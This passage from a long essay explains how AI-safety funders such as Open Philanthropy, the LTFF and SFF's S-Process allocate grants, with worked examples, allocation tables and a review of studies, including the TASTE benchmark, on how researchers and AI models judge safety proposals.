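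Open Philanthropy didn't publish the individual votes. Its method treated supporters and opponents differently. If five members each divide $10 million, and one gives MIRI $5 million while the other four give it nothing, MIRI receives the average, $1 million. A member who thinks MIRI is harmful can't vote for less than zero, but an LTFF manager who agreed could give a score of −5 and pull the average down. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and handed its work to two of its grantmaking teams.

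### The Long-Term Future Fund's opposite reading

The LTFF granted MIRI $50,000 about a month after the committee's first award. Habryka's explanation of the grant was far more favourable than anything Open Philanthropy had published about MIRI's research. He compared MIRI's aims to the work of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, who created basic theories of computation and information, and thought that building advanced AI safely might well require a theory of this kind.

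In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, he also cited logical induction. He called the result surprising and took it as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress, although he wasn't sure the insight would be useful. The same work had impressed Open Philanthropy's unnamed reviewer, so the two funders were closer on technical progress in 2019 than they would have been in 2016. They still differed about how much a theory of reasoning was likely to matter.

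They also drew different conclusions from MIRI's independence. Open Philanthropy expected safety research to work best close to the leading edge of machine learning, so in 2016 it worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and little practical experience in the field. Habryka was impressed that MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status. He saw this as a sign of integrity, and expected them to often be right even when he couldn't follow their reasons.

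Open Philanthropy was the more sceptical funder, but it initially awarded over 40 times as much as the LTFF did that spring. Habryka had limited the LTFF's grant only because MIRI was already well funded, and said he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away. He wasn't comfortable with this reason for limiting the grant. He argued that if a few organisations do most of the good, the best ones may deserve more money even after they have met their immediate needs. The LTFF gave MIRI another $100,000 in 2020, according to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

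The two funders' support wasn't independent either. Habryka listed the backing of other funders he trusted, including Open Philanthropy, among his reasons for supporting MIRI, though Open Philanthropy had made its first grant despite strong reservations about the research.

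## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund's allocation tables show

Open Philanthropy's committee averaged its members' votes and published only the result. SFF publishes more of its calculations, and the groups of Recommenders in its tables often appear to disagree widely. In 2025, one group recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI and another recommended nothing. But SFF's method lets one person's choice change everyone else's, so these figures are hard to interpret without understanding the method.

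### From curves to grants

The S in S-Process stands for "simulation". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and four-time Recommender, described the steps of the process after his first round in 2021, when SFF distributed $9.6 million. He wrote in 2026 that its core had stayed the same.

Tallinn chooses the Recommenders. He looks for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, and chooses partly at random. The Recommenders then declare their conflicts of interest. A Recommender who has a conflict with an organisation can answer questions about it but can't fund it.

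For each application they evaluate, Recommenders draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already has. In 2021 they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the line between those points. They also drew a curve for an imaginary organisation called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round.

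The software then goes through the Recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 from one Recommender's budget to the applicant whose next dollar that Recommender values most. Each gift moves the applicant along every Recommender's curve, so another $1,000 to that applicant usually looks less valuable to all of them. This continues until the money runs out.

Only the relative heights of one person's curves affect the result. If a Recommender doubled every value, the grants would stay the same, so one person's 10 and another's 4 don't show who thinks a project matters more. Mowshowitz also thought realistic estimates for different organisations should differ by orders of magnitude, but nobody in his group entered numbers that far apart, and they were mostly ranking the applicants. So even the private curves would be a rough measure of relevance.

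Tallinn sets the budgets using his own curves, which show how much he values letting each Recommender direct another dollar. In 2021, the Recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least, not counting money they chose to hold. Recommenders don't know their final budgets while they work, so their rankings have to make sense for a wide range of amounts.

Before the amounts became final, the 2021 group held four long meetings and voted on which discussions would be most valuable, using software that showed where members disagreed. Mowshowitz asked a question about the EA Infrastructure Fund, another member of EA Funds, that made the case clearer to a colleague. The colleague changed their mind and gave the fund much more than Mowshowitz thought it should get, so the discussion did not bring their views closer together.

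SFF doesn't publish the curves from before or after these discussions. It says Recommenders may publish their own initial and final inputs if they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of anonymous colleagues. A few complete sets of these inputs would show much more about disagreement than the public table does.

### The Synthetic Mean

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a non-human participant in the simulation, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It averages all the Recommenders' curves, giving each person equal influence, and then recommends grants from its own share of the money.

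The average can favour an organisation that is nobody's first choice. Suppose three Recommenders each have a different favourite, which they value at 10 and the other two value at 0. All three value project C at 6, and every value falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. After $40,000, a favourite's value has fallen to 6, the same as C's, so Recommenders with budgets of $40,000 or less would give nothing to C. In the average, C starts at 6 and each favourite at 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, so C would receive money first under the Synthetic Mean.

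This partly corrects for the turns favouring enthusiasm. Mowshowitz had suggested something similar after the 2021 round. He wanted SFF to pay first for organisations that most Recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money, so that no Recommender had to spend their own budget on a shared choice.

### Where the money came from in 2025

SFF had expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. The increase was very uneven.

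| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | SFF's earlier estimate | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean | None | No separate estimate | $3.58 million |

The Freedom Track directed about $4.7 million per Recommender, compared with $600,000 for the Fairness Track. Zeros from the Fairness Track are less surprising because its members had much less to spend. Relative to their budgets, the Fairness Recommenders backed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research group, more strongly than the Freedom Recommenders backed MIRI. GovAI's $318,000 was 18% of the Fairness Track's total, while MIRI's much larger sum was 11% of the Freedom Track's.

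The track names are also a weak guide to what each group funded. Every Recommender could consider every eligible application, and SFF warned that Recommenders had crossed track boundaries enough to make the distinctions less meaningful. Applications that named freedom as an aim, with or without fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources, so the Freedom Track must have given at least $2.17 million to applications that hadn't named freedom.

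The table has 88 rows, a few of them for separate projects at the same organisation. Counting the rows by track, and leaving out the Synthetic Mean, gives these totals:

| Tracks that recommended money | Rows |
|---|---|
| Main only | 11 |
| Freedom only | 19 |
| Fairness only | 3 |
| Main and Freedom | 37 |
| Main and Fairness | 3 |
| Freedom and Fairness | 6 |
| All three | 9 |

Of the 88 recipients, 33 received support from one track, 46 from two, and nine from all three. These counts can overstate shared support because some contributions were tiny. For example, the Fairness Track recommended $1,000 for EthicsNet Creed.Space, while the Freedom Track recommended $79,000. For 51 of the 88 recipients, a single track supplied at least 90% of the three tracks' combined funding.

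SFF considered about 120 proposals in 2025, but the table omits the roughly 30 that received nothing, which affects how much the tracks appear to agree. The Main Track funded 60 of the 88 listed rows, the Freedom Track funded 71, and both funded 46. If each had chosen at random from the listed rows, they would have shared about 48 (60 × 71 ÷ 88), so by that comparison they agreed slightly less than chance would predict. If they had chosen at random from all 120 proposals, they would have shared only about 36, which is fewer than the 46 they both funded.

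The second comparison is fairer because it includes proposals that both tracks passed over. It suggests that the two groups favoured many of the same applicants. It can't show why, because the Recommenders had talked to one another and seen the same early grants from SFF's Speculators, the trusted people who decide which applicants reach the round.

### Five contrasting rows

The amounts below are in thousands of dollars. FAR AI does technical safety research, and Palisade Research tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

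| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 |
| AI Safety Camp | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Palisade has the clearest shared support. It received similar amounts from the two larger tracks and more from the Synthetic Mean. FAR AI received almost three quarters of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean, which would make sense if many Recommenders liked it moderately but had other favourites, like project C in the example.

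MIRI and AI Safety Camp both depended heavily on the Freedom Track. The LTFF had funded AI Safety Camp four times despite Habryka's doubts. It looks as if a single member of the track championed each organization, but the table can't establish this because it doesn't divide a track's money among its members or show what the other tracks would have done if the Freedom Track had given nothing.

### Why a zero is not a vote against

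In another invented example, a Recommender approves of a project but gives it nothing. R1 and R2 each have $50,000. R1 values the first dollar to project A at 10 and the first dollar to project B at zero. R2 values them at 4 and 6. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the project has received $100,000.

Suppose R2 is the only funder and gives *a* thousand dollars to A and *b* thousand to B. R2 should divide the money so that the next dollar does equal good at either project:

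4 × (1 − a/100) = 6 × (1 − b/100), where a + b = 50

The solution is $10,000 for A and $40,000 for B. At that point R2 values another dollar to either project at 3.6.

If R1 has already given A $50,000, R2 values the next dollar to A at only 2. R2 values the first dollar to B at 6, and would still value another at 3 after giving B its whole budget, so it gives A nothing. The result is the same if R1 and R2 take turns, because R2 always values the next dollar to B more than the next dollar to A.

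A public table would show $50,000 from R1 to A and zero from R2. They disagree less sharply than these figures suggest, because R2 would have funded A if R1 hadn't. Even after R1's gift, R2 would have given A $8,000 and B $72,000 with a larger budget of $80,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has run simulations like this on real applications. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* lists the extra grants the fund would have made with a larger total budget and no change in the Recommenders' opinions of any applicant.

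If a third Recommender, R3, thought project A was dangerous, R3 would also give it zero, and the table would look the same as if R3 mildly approved. Mowshowitz proposed that SFF allow negative values, as the LTFF did, and make them highly visible to other Recommenders, because under the existing rules one enthusiast could fund something that everyone else considered harmful.

His own view of Ought changed, but an allocation table wouldn't show it, because he would have allocated nothing both before and after. Ought was building tools that used the language model GPT-3 to help with research. At first he thought this would do net harm, because it would speed up the production of unoriginal papers more than real thinking. Then he learned that Ought was also testing a theory about how to divide large tasks into small ones that an aligned AI system could do. He came to expect a small benefit and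 no longer wanted to prevent the grant, but he wasn't excited enough to fund it himself.

A zero also means less when good applicants are competing for scarce money. In 2021, Mowshowitz believed that any Recommender who controlled the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant mostly had to persuade one person that it was better than nothing. By contrast, *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) described lots of great opportunities. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reported even more strong applications, and many of the organisations were outgrowing SFF's ability to support them. A Recommender in 2025 could easily give nothing to work they considered excellent.

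### Unread applications and conflicts of interest

Some zeros may mean that the Recommender never formed an opinion on the proposal. Staff at SFC, the company that helps run SFF, said that Recommenders in 2026 had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that the required workload was otherwise the same as in 2025. A Recommender who did the minimum would have formed opinions on about 42% of the proposals in 2025 and 25% in 2026.

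Conflicts of interest can also have a large effect. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Under the rules Mowshowitz described, neither could have funded it, so the Main Track's $46,000 for MIRI would have come from at most four people, and the two members who knew it best would have had no say over the amount. That doesn't explain why the other four gave so little, but they may have expected the Freedom Track to cover most of MIRI's needs.

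The pattern is reversed for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. The Main Track recommended $1,245,000 for it and the Freedom Track only $26,000. Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track Recommender in 2025, couldn't fund Lightcone in 2021 because he wrote on LessWrong and had close ties to the team. He thought this conflict of interest had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. SFF doesn't say who had conflicts in 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether one also reduced Lightcone's funding that year.

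### Large amounts can mislead too

The size of a recommendation depends partly on how much the applicant can use. Suppose a Recommender values the first dollar to each of two organisations at 10. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $100,000 for the first organisation and $1 million for the second. If the Recommender stops when the next dollar is worth 5, the first gets $50,000 and the second gets $500,000, even though the Recommender valued the first dollar to each equally.

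In 2021, Mowshowitz was excited about the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians working on problems they considered important for AI safety, and later regretted not giving it more. He blamed the software's default curves and the institute's reasonable funding request. He advised future applicants to ask for lots of money and have a credible plan for spending it.

Matching pledges added another complication in 2025. An organisation could take part of its funding as a pledge to match outside donations, and SFF's algorithm then raised the organisation's evaluation to reflect the money the pledge would attract. Of the 88 recipients, 29 had such a pledge. FAR AI's pledge was $719,000 at a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise $2,876,000 to claim the full amount. GovAI took $696,000 of its $756,000 as a matching pledge and chose the same rate.

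This may help explain why both organisations received so much under the Synthetic Mean. Their totals reflect both the Recommenders' opinions of their work and the organisations' own decision to risk a pledge. MIRI took $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000 this way, at a rate of one to one. SFF didn't publish what any of the three would have received without the boost.

### What the Recommenders disagreed about

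SFF asks the Freedom Track to look for ways AI could protect free speech, privacy and self-government, and asks the Fairness Track to consider monopolies, discrimination and who benefits from AI. Only the Fairness Track funded Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, giving it $170,000. The lab is a natural fit for that track, so the lack of funding from other tracks is weak evidence about whether their Recommenders thought its work was good.

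The tracks' mandates explain much less about their difference over MIRI. The Main Track had the broadest remit and could have funded MIRI generously, but the Freedom Track gave it far more, even though MIRI is best known for its work on human extinction. The individuals in each group, and the conflicts among them, probably mattered more than the track's name.

Differences in priorities may explain some of the gap on biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put SFF's biosecurity spending at about $2.5 million. The Main Track recommended $2,177,000 for SecureBio and its SecureDNA project, and the Freedom Track recommended $77,000. The Freedom Recommenders may have cared more about AI, or they may have seen that these organisations already had plenty of money, and the table is consistent with both explanations.

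Recommenders' own accounts are better evidence about their values. In 2021 Mowshowitz considered an application from a group concerned with s-risks, which are possible futures with enormous amounts of suffering. He thought people's concern about s-risks was a bigger problem than the risks themselves. Someone who gave great weight to preventing suffering would start from nearly the opposite position, even if they agreed with him about the quality of the group's work. He eventually supported the application because the group had a reasonable plan for limiting the harm he feared, and he liked much of its other work.

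Other disagreements were about facts. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) looks for ways to feed people after a nuclear war. In 2021 some Recommenders questioned whether it could grow, whether its ideas were practical, and whether it was honest about its impact. The last concern was mainly that ALLFED hadn't corrected an error a critic had pointed out in its estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war.

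As Mowshowitz understood the objection, ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates without allowing for the years in which no war had happened. In a hypothetical case, one expert puts the chance of war at 0.1% a year and another at 3%, for an average of 1.55%. If both start out equally credible and 76 years then pass without a war, the second expert's estimate should keep only about 10% of the weight, because a 3% yearly risk would probably have led to a war by then. The weighted average is then about 0.4%.

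ALLFED replied that the model it cited had already taken the absence of past wars into account, so another reduction would count the same evidence twice. After several hours of discussion with Mowshowitz, ALLFED lowered its estimate but said its work was still highly competitive with AI safety. Mowshowitz had made his own calculation during the round and found the grant worthwhile anyway. The Recommenders broadly agreed to fund ALLFED and differed mainly over how much money it could use. The highest figure largely determined how much it received.

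Mowshowitz liked the idea behind PrivateARPA but doubted that the team could carry it out. His notes were later lost, and he worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions and made a mistake. A Recommender who valued the project's success equally but knew the team well might have funded it.

Judgements of harm were harder to reconcile. The 2021 group debated whether scientific progress was good if it might also bring dangerous AI sooner. They agreed to treat science and growth as beneficial, with a discount for that risk, and to oppose work that particularly boosted advanced AI. Members were free to fund projects that others considered harmful, but they took the objections into account, and several of those projects received no funding. SFF's tables omit unfunded applicants, so they leave out the cases where objections had the most effect.

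### Objections that SFF published

The 2025 table contains a little dissent. SFF marks a recommendation with an asterisk if a Recommender wants to disown it publicly, and with two if at least two people do. Only two of the 88 rows have a mark. Zig Zag Technology, which received $30,000 from the Freedom Track, has one asterisk. Ovelle Bio has two, though it received $559,000 from the Main Track and $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean.

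SFF doesn't give the objectors' names or reasons. The marks also appear only when people choose to object publicly, so the other 86 grants may have had opponents too. Still, Ovelle Bio's row shows that the average can favour an organisation that at least two Recommenders strongly opposed.

SFF handled objections differently in 2021. Under the original rule, a single objector could keep a grant off the public list, but the grant would still be made. Mowshowitz thought not using this veto would look like an endorsement. He and his colleagues unanimously gave up the veto so that SFF could list all the grants without implying that everyone approved of them.

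One Recommender would have kept only one grant off the list, the grant to AI Objectives, a project at the Foresight Institute. He thought the project had a harmful political agenda, though he saw some value in its research. Other Recommenders were more worried that people would come to associate AI safety with those politics. The disagreement is public only because he wrote about it.

In seven rows of the table, Speculators had already given the applicant more than the final recommendation from the Recommenders and the Synthetic Mean. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000 against a final recommendation of $85,000, and the Secure AI Project had received $520,000 against one of $383,000. The seven differences add up to $590,000.

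The Speculators and the Recommenders judged the same applicants for the same funder, so their decisions are unusually direct evidence. But the Speculators acted months earlier, for applicants who might have needed money quickly, and the Recommenders had more information. The count also leaves out applicants who received an early grant but no recommendation, and the two groups may have differed most on those applicants.

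### The 2026 round and Lightcone Commons

SFF kept the three tracks for 2026 and planned to announce their recommendations in September, with results from the climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement rounds to follow by the end of November. Each of those rounds has its own Recommenders, and SFF evaluates a proposal in only one round, so the tables can't show whether climate specialists and AI specialists would value the same project differently.

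Recommenders' accounts of the main round are another reason to treat the numbers with caution. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a Main Track Recommender, whom a colleague calls Zach, wrote that he probably hadn't read a single application in full. Recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He thought that some colleagues misunderstood the curves and that several had left the matching-pledge settings at their defaults.

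One experienced Recommender's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with funding beyond $1.7 million. Zach objected, and the Recommender raised the limit for some applicants. A colleague who thought they might be that Recommender replied that the figure had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism. If Zach was right about the curves, some of the differences in a final table would come from mistakes in using the software.

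SFC's staff disputed several of Zach's claims, saying that Recommenders did divide up the detailed investigations and that SFF did interview users about its software. Zach thought the grants were moderately good, probably more than half as valuable as those a better system could make with the same budget. He attributed part of the shortfall to real disagreement with other Recommenders or funders and a large part to the process. Mowshowitz considered Zach's specific criticisms valid and said the process was under a lot of strain, but he still viewed it positively overall.

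The Recommenders' numbers may also reflect what they expect Tallinn to like. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that they compete for his trust, which gives them a reason to recommend grants he will be happy to make. Habryka counters in the same piece that evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another's work, whereas a foundation's staff tend to present a united front to the donor. Both effects could be present, and Tallinn's preferences could bring the final amounts closer together even where the Recommenders' views differ.

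Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka started, has no tracks, so its first round has no direct counterpart to SFF's columns. It may also treat shared support differently from SFF. According to Habryka, evaluators who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount they both support, and the one who wants to give more pays the rest.

If R1 and R2 had $50,000 each, this rule would give project A about $57,000, including $7,000 from R2. That $7,000 would make R2's approval visible, whereas SFF's turns would reduce it to zero. Mowshowitz described the platform's method more loosely, as evaluators taking turns to fund their best remaining option, which would keep R2's approval hidden.

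Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can ignore applications outside their expertise. Mowshowitz planned to leave out anything beyond his main interests by default. This should save evaluators a lot of time, but a missing recommendation often won't reflect any judgement of the project.

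## Studies in which several judges score the same work

Neither SFF nor the LTFF published the scores its evaluators gave before they talked to one another. But a few researchers have asked several people to judge the same AI safety work separately. Nearly all of these judges were researchers, not fund managers, so the results apply to funders only indirectly.

### Six people compare nine grants

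In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six people how valuable nine grants had been, all made by Open Philanthropy to reduce AI risk. The grants included $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley, $525,000 for Ought and $429,770 for GovAI's work at Oxford on the global politics of AI.

The judges were Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one anonymous person. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety and Open Philanthropy's grants. Most spent two to three hours on the exercise.

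The judges estimated how much good each grant had done that would not have happened without it, relative to the other grants. Sempere asked about the value of the grant rather than the project, so excellent research that another funder would have paid for could score close to zero.

Each judge estimated the grants' value in two ways. In an app, they compared pairs of grants and entered a range for each comparison, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable". They also sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with one reference grant in its group, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy.

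Sempere then checked whether each judge's two ranges for the same grant overlapped. Each range was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer, so a judge who gives 10 to 100 by one method and 500 to 1,000 by the other is being inconsistent. Five judges used both methods on all nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 cases their two ranges didn't overlap. Sempere was very surprised by this and wrote that the estimates "did not tend to overlap", which is a little too strong, since 26 of the 45 pairs did.

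One judge gave ranges that didn't overlap for six of the nine grants, while another did so for only one. The second judge isn't necessarily more accurate, because a judge can make ranges overlap by making them very wide.

The judges next saw their two sets of estimates side by side and gave a best guess. One assigned 71% of the nine grants' total value to the Oxford grant, 3.3 times as much as to the next best. Many of the others also thought a single grant accounted for most of the value. They broadly agreed that some grants were close to worthless, but disagreed about whether any had done harm.

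### What an hour of discussion did

About a month later, the judges discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. Sempere found the new estimates fairly consistent with one another. On a scale where all nine grants total about 100 points, the narrowest of the six ranges for the first grant on the list was 48 to 90, and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. Another judge's range was −16 to 54. All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54.

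The overlap between the judges' ranges is weak evidence of agreement, because a range of 0.1 to 1,000 would overlap with almost any positive estimate. The judge who allowed for a negative value thought the grant might have done harm. One of the six judges had also missed the discussion and only read the notes.

Sempere treated the convergence as a weak sign that the estimates had become more accurate. The judges might have learned the same facts from one another or deferred to whoever knew most about each grant, but they might also have given in to social pressure. He had also sent them a briefing that included some of his own opinions, which could have made their estimates more alike from the start. He suggested asking a separate group to judge the same grants independently, which would be a much better test.

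Sempere also tried estimating GovAI's effect on existential risk directly, and this shows how far one person's figures can move in a single sitting. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that the company DeepMind would be responsible. He then supposed that GovAI's work raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying these gives:

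0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 0.16 percentage points

He reported half that, 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and revised the last one, the answer rose to 0.52. A reader objected that the calculation left out GovAI's main effect, bringing people into the field. That objection is about how the work reduces risk, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't settle it.

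### Similar rankings, very different values

Sempere had run an earlier study that year, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), in which six judges used the same kind of app to compare 15 pieces of research. These ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Four of the judges also took part in the grants experiment. A fifth, Linch Zhang, later wrote the LTFF's 2024 payout report.

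The judges ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much the works differed in value. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable work roughly 130,000 times as valuable as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude).

The judges also contradicted themselves. Yagudin rated one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Multiplied together, those ratings make the first work 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but Yagudin rated it 33 times as valuable when comparing the two directly. Leech took particular care to be consistent, but one of his direct comparisons gave a ratio of 10, while Sempere got 50,000 by multiplying Leech's intermediate comparisons.

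Contradictory answers like these can still be useful. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) treats the exercise as a statistical problem in which many relative judgements help to estimate the value of each item. Statisticians usually handle ratios on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. On that scale, Yagudin's two answers are 2.6 and 1.5, and an estimate between them can be better than either. But combining answers only helps with random errors. If a judge consistently overrates a certain kind of research, more comparisons by the same judge won't reveal it.

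A funder who can support only a few projects mostly needs to rank them correctly. The values assigned to the projects matter more when the funder is deciding how much to give each one, or whether to save the money for later. Recommenders in the S-Process are asked for values of this kind.

The agreement about order may not carry over to grantmaking, though, because the works varied so much. Almost anyone would rank Shannon's paper above a forum comment, but applications near a fund's threshold are much more alike. Zhang commented that he had very little intuition for the impact of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply, and nobody had time for that while comparing 15 works in an hour or two.

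Sempere guessed that funders in effective altruism have preferences as inconsistent as these. This is plausible, especially since he expected this group to influence several million dollars of grants, but he didn't test it on funders.

### How TASTE measured agreement about research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most detailed study of how AI safety researchers judge proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton collected the human judgements to compare with those of AI models, because they wanted to know whether models can judge safety research as well as people do. Baig worked on the study as a fellow at Anthropic, the AI company that employs Joren and Benton.

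In one study, the judges were 10 researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, recruited from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and Constellation, a research centre. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, wrote three short proposals in response to each of 45 questions about AI safety, 135 in total. For each question, four of the researchers each scored the three proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

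The researchers were told to imagine they were mentors choosing four-month projects for two junior researchers. An overall score of 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher, and a score of 1 meant typical output from a language model. They were also told to mark down ideas that repeated published work and to ignore how well a proposal answered the question. They scored the research question and the method separately, but Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the overall scores.

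This setup avoids some of the difficulties in interpreting grant decisions, because the judges did not have to assess an applicant or consider whether another funder would pay. But the overall score still combined relevance, novelty and the quality of the plan.

The study measured pairwise agreement, the share of cases in which two researchers preferred the same proposal out of two, excluding ties. It compared researchers from different discussion pairs, who hadn't talked to each other about the proposals. Agreement on their initial judgements was 53%, barely better than guessing.

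The benchmark uses a much more selective set of 92 pairs. In each pair, a researcher had strong confidence in their judgement of both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the "correct" answer. No proposal could appear in more than 10 pairs.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, because the proposals answered different questions. The study then compared one outside researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. For example, if the original researcher gave the proposals a 4 and a 2, and the two outside researchers gave them a 3 and a 2 respectively, that counted as agreement. Seven of the 92 pairs produced only ties, and agreement on the other 85 was 77%.

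The 77% figure is how often other researchers favour the same proposal when one researcher, after a discussion, is confident that it is much better. It does not measure how often two safety researchers agree about a typical pair of proposals. *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a more conventional measure. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

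### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose between two proposals by tossing coins will agree half the time. The usual correction subtracts the agreement expected from guessing and divides by the most that judges could gain over guessing:

(0.77 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the study's other figures with the same correction.

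| Judgements compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 0.06 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | −0.02 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 0.18 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 0.36 |
| The benchmark's 85 testable pairs | 77% | 0.54 |
| The 50 pairs another researcher scored in full | 83% | 0.66 |

The correction is valid here because there are only two possible answers, the study leaves out ties, and it doesn't matter which proposal comes first. It would be wrong for decisions where one answer is much more common. The LTFF funded about 30% of applications in the year to March 2023. Two managers who each approved 30% at random would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), mostly on rejections. If they actually agreed 77% of the time, the corrected figure would be (0.77 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or about 0.45.

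The correction for guessing also does not account for how the study chose its pairs. Judges agree more often on pairs selected because someone considers them clear-cut, so the 0.54 applies to those pairs and not to AI safety proposals in general.

The figure is rough even for those pairs. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way even if all 85 pairs were independent, and they weren't, because the same proposals and judges appear repeatedly. Two of the 10 researchers supplied 65 of the 92 correct answers. The result also depends on which pairs the study dropped to meet the limit of 10 per proposal. When Baig and colleagues made part of that choice at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

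### What the researchers disagreed about

The headline figures overstate the effect of discussion. Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% among the judgements that researchers were confident about, but across all judgements, agreement with outsiders fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. People who discuss their scores can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with outsiders. Still, for the confident judgements, averaging a researcher's initial scores with their partner's gave only 57% agreement, so discussion probably added something that averaging didn't.

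The researchers recorded their discussions, and an AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations.
- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.
- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.
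- Confusing text accounted for 6%, and uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question for 5%.
- The rest had other causes.

Almost a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or not knowing the literature, which a conversation can often fix. The reviewers of MIRI's delays paper had a similar problem with earlier work. Another 44% came from expectations and priorities. These disagreements are closer to fund managers' arguments about relevance, and talking is less likely to resolve them.

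The researchers also had only about 10 minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. Habryka thought checking a skilled proposal from a stranger took the LTFF at least five extra hours. More time would presumably have prevented some of the misreadings, though it might also have given the researchers more reasons to disagree.

When the team tried other comparisons without a discussion stage or confidence ratings, agreement stayed at around 50%. Agreement was also much lower on another 24 questions, which only four of the researchers worked on, and the team left these out of the benchmark.

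### How AI models did

Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best model in the study, matching the chosen answers 60% of the time. Most of the others did no better than guessing. When Fable 5 was given the questions, it matched 69% of the time on proposals that answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, it gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, which judges were supposed to ignore.

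A reader objected that the human figure was recorded after the researchers had discussed the work, while the models had no discussion. One of the study's creators agreed in a reply under the LessWrong post that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, but added that each judgement came from only two people, who had each spent less than an hour on it.

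A model that fails this test isn't necessarily a bad judge of research. The answers counted as correct are one researcher's opinions, and for 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside scores favoured the proposal the researcher didn't. A model could lose points for being right where the researcher was wrong, but nobody can tell how often that happened.

### Surveys that rate whole research areas

Surveys can collect opinions from more people by asking about research areas instead of individual proposals. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security, and reported where their ratings varied most.

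The specialists disagreed more about work that puts safety mechanisms into practice than about work that evaluates risks. Three of the 10 areas with the most varied ratings concerned the security of hardware and infrastructure. The specialists also disagreed about several areas of basic theory, particularly about their tractability, or how easy it is to make progress. Specialists can agree that a theory of safe AI would be extremely valuable but disagree about whether anyone can produce one.

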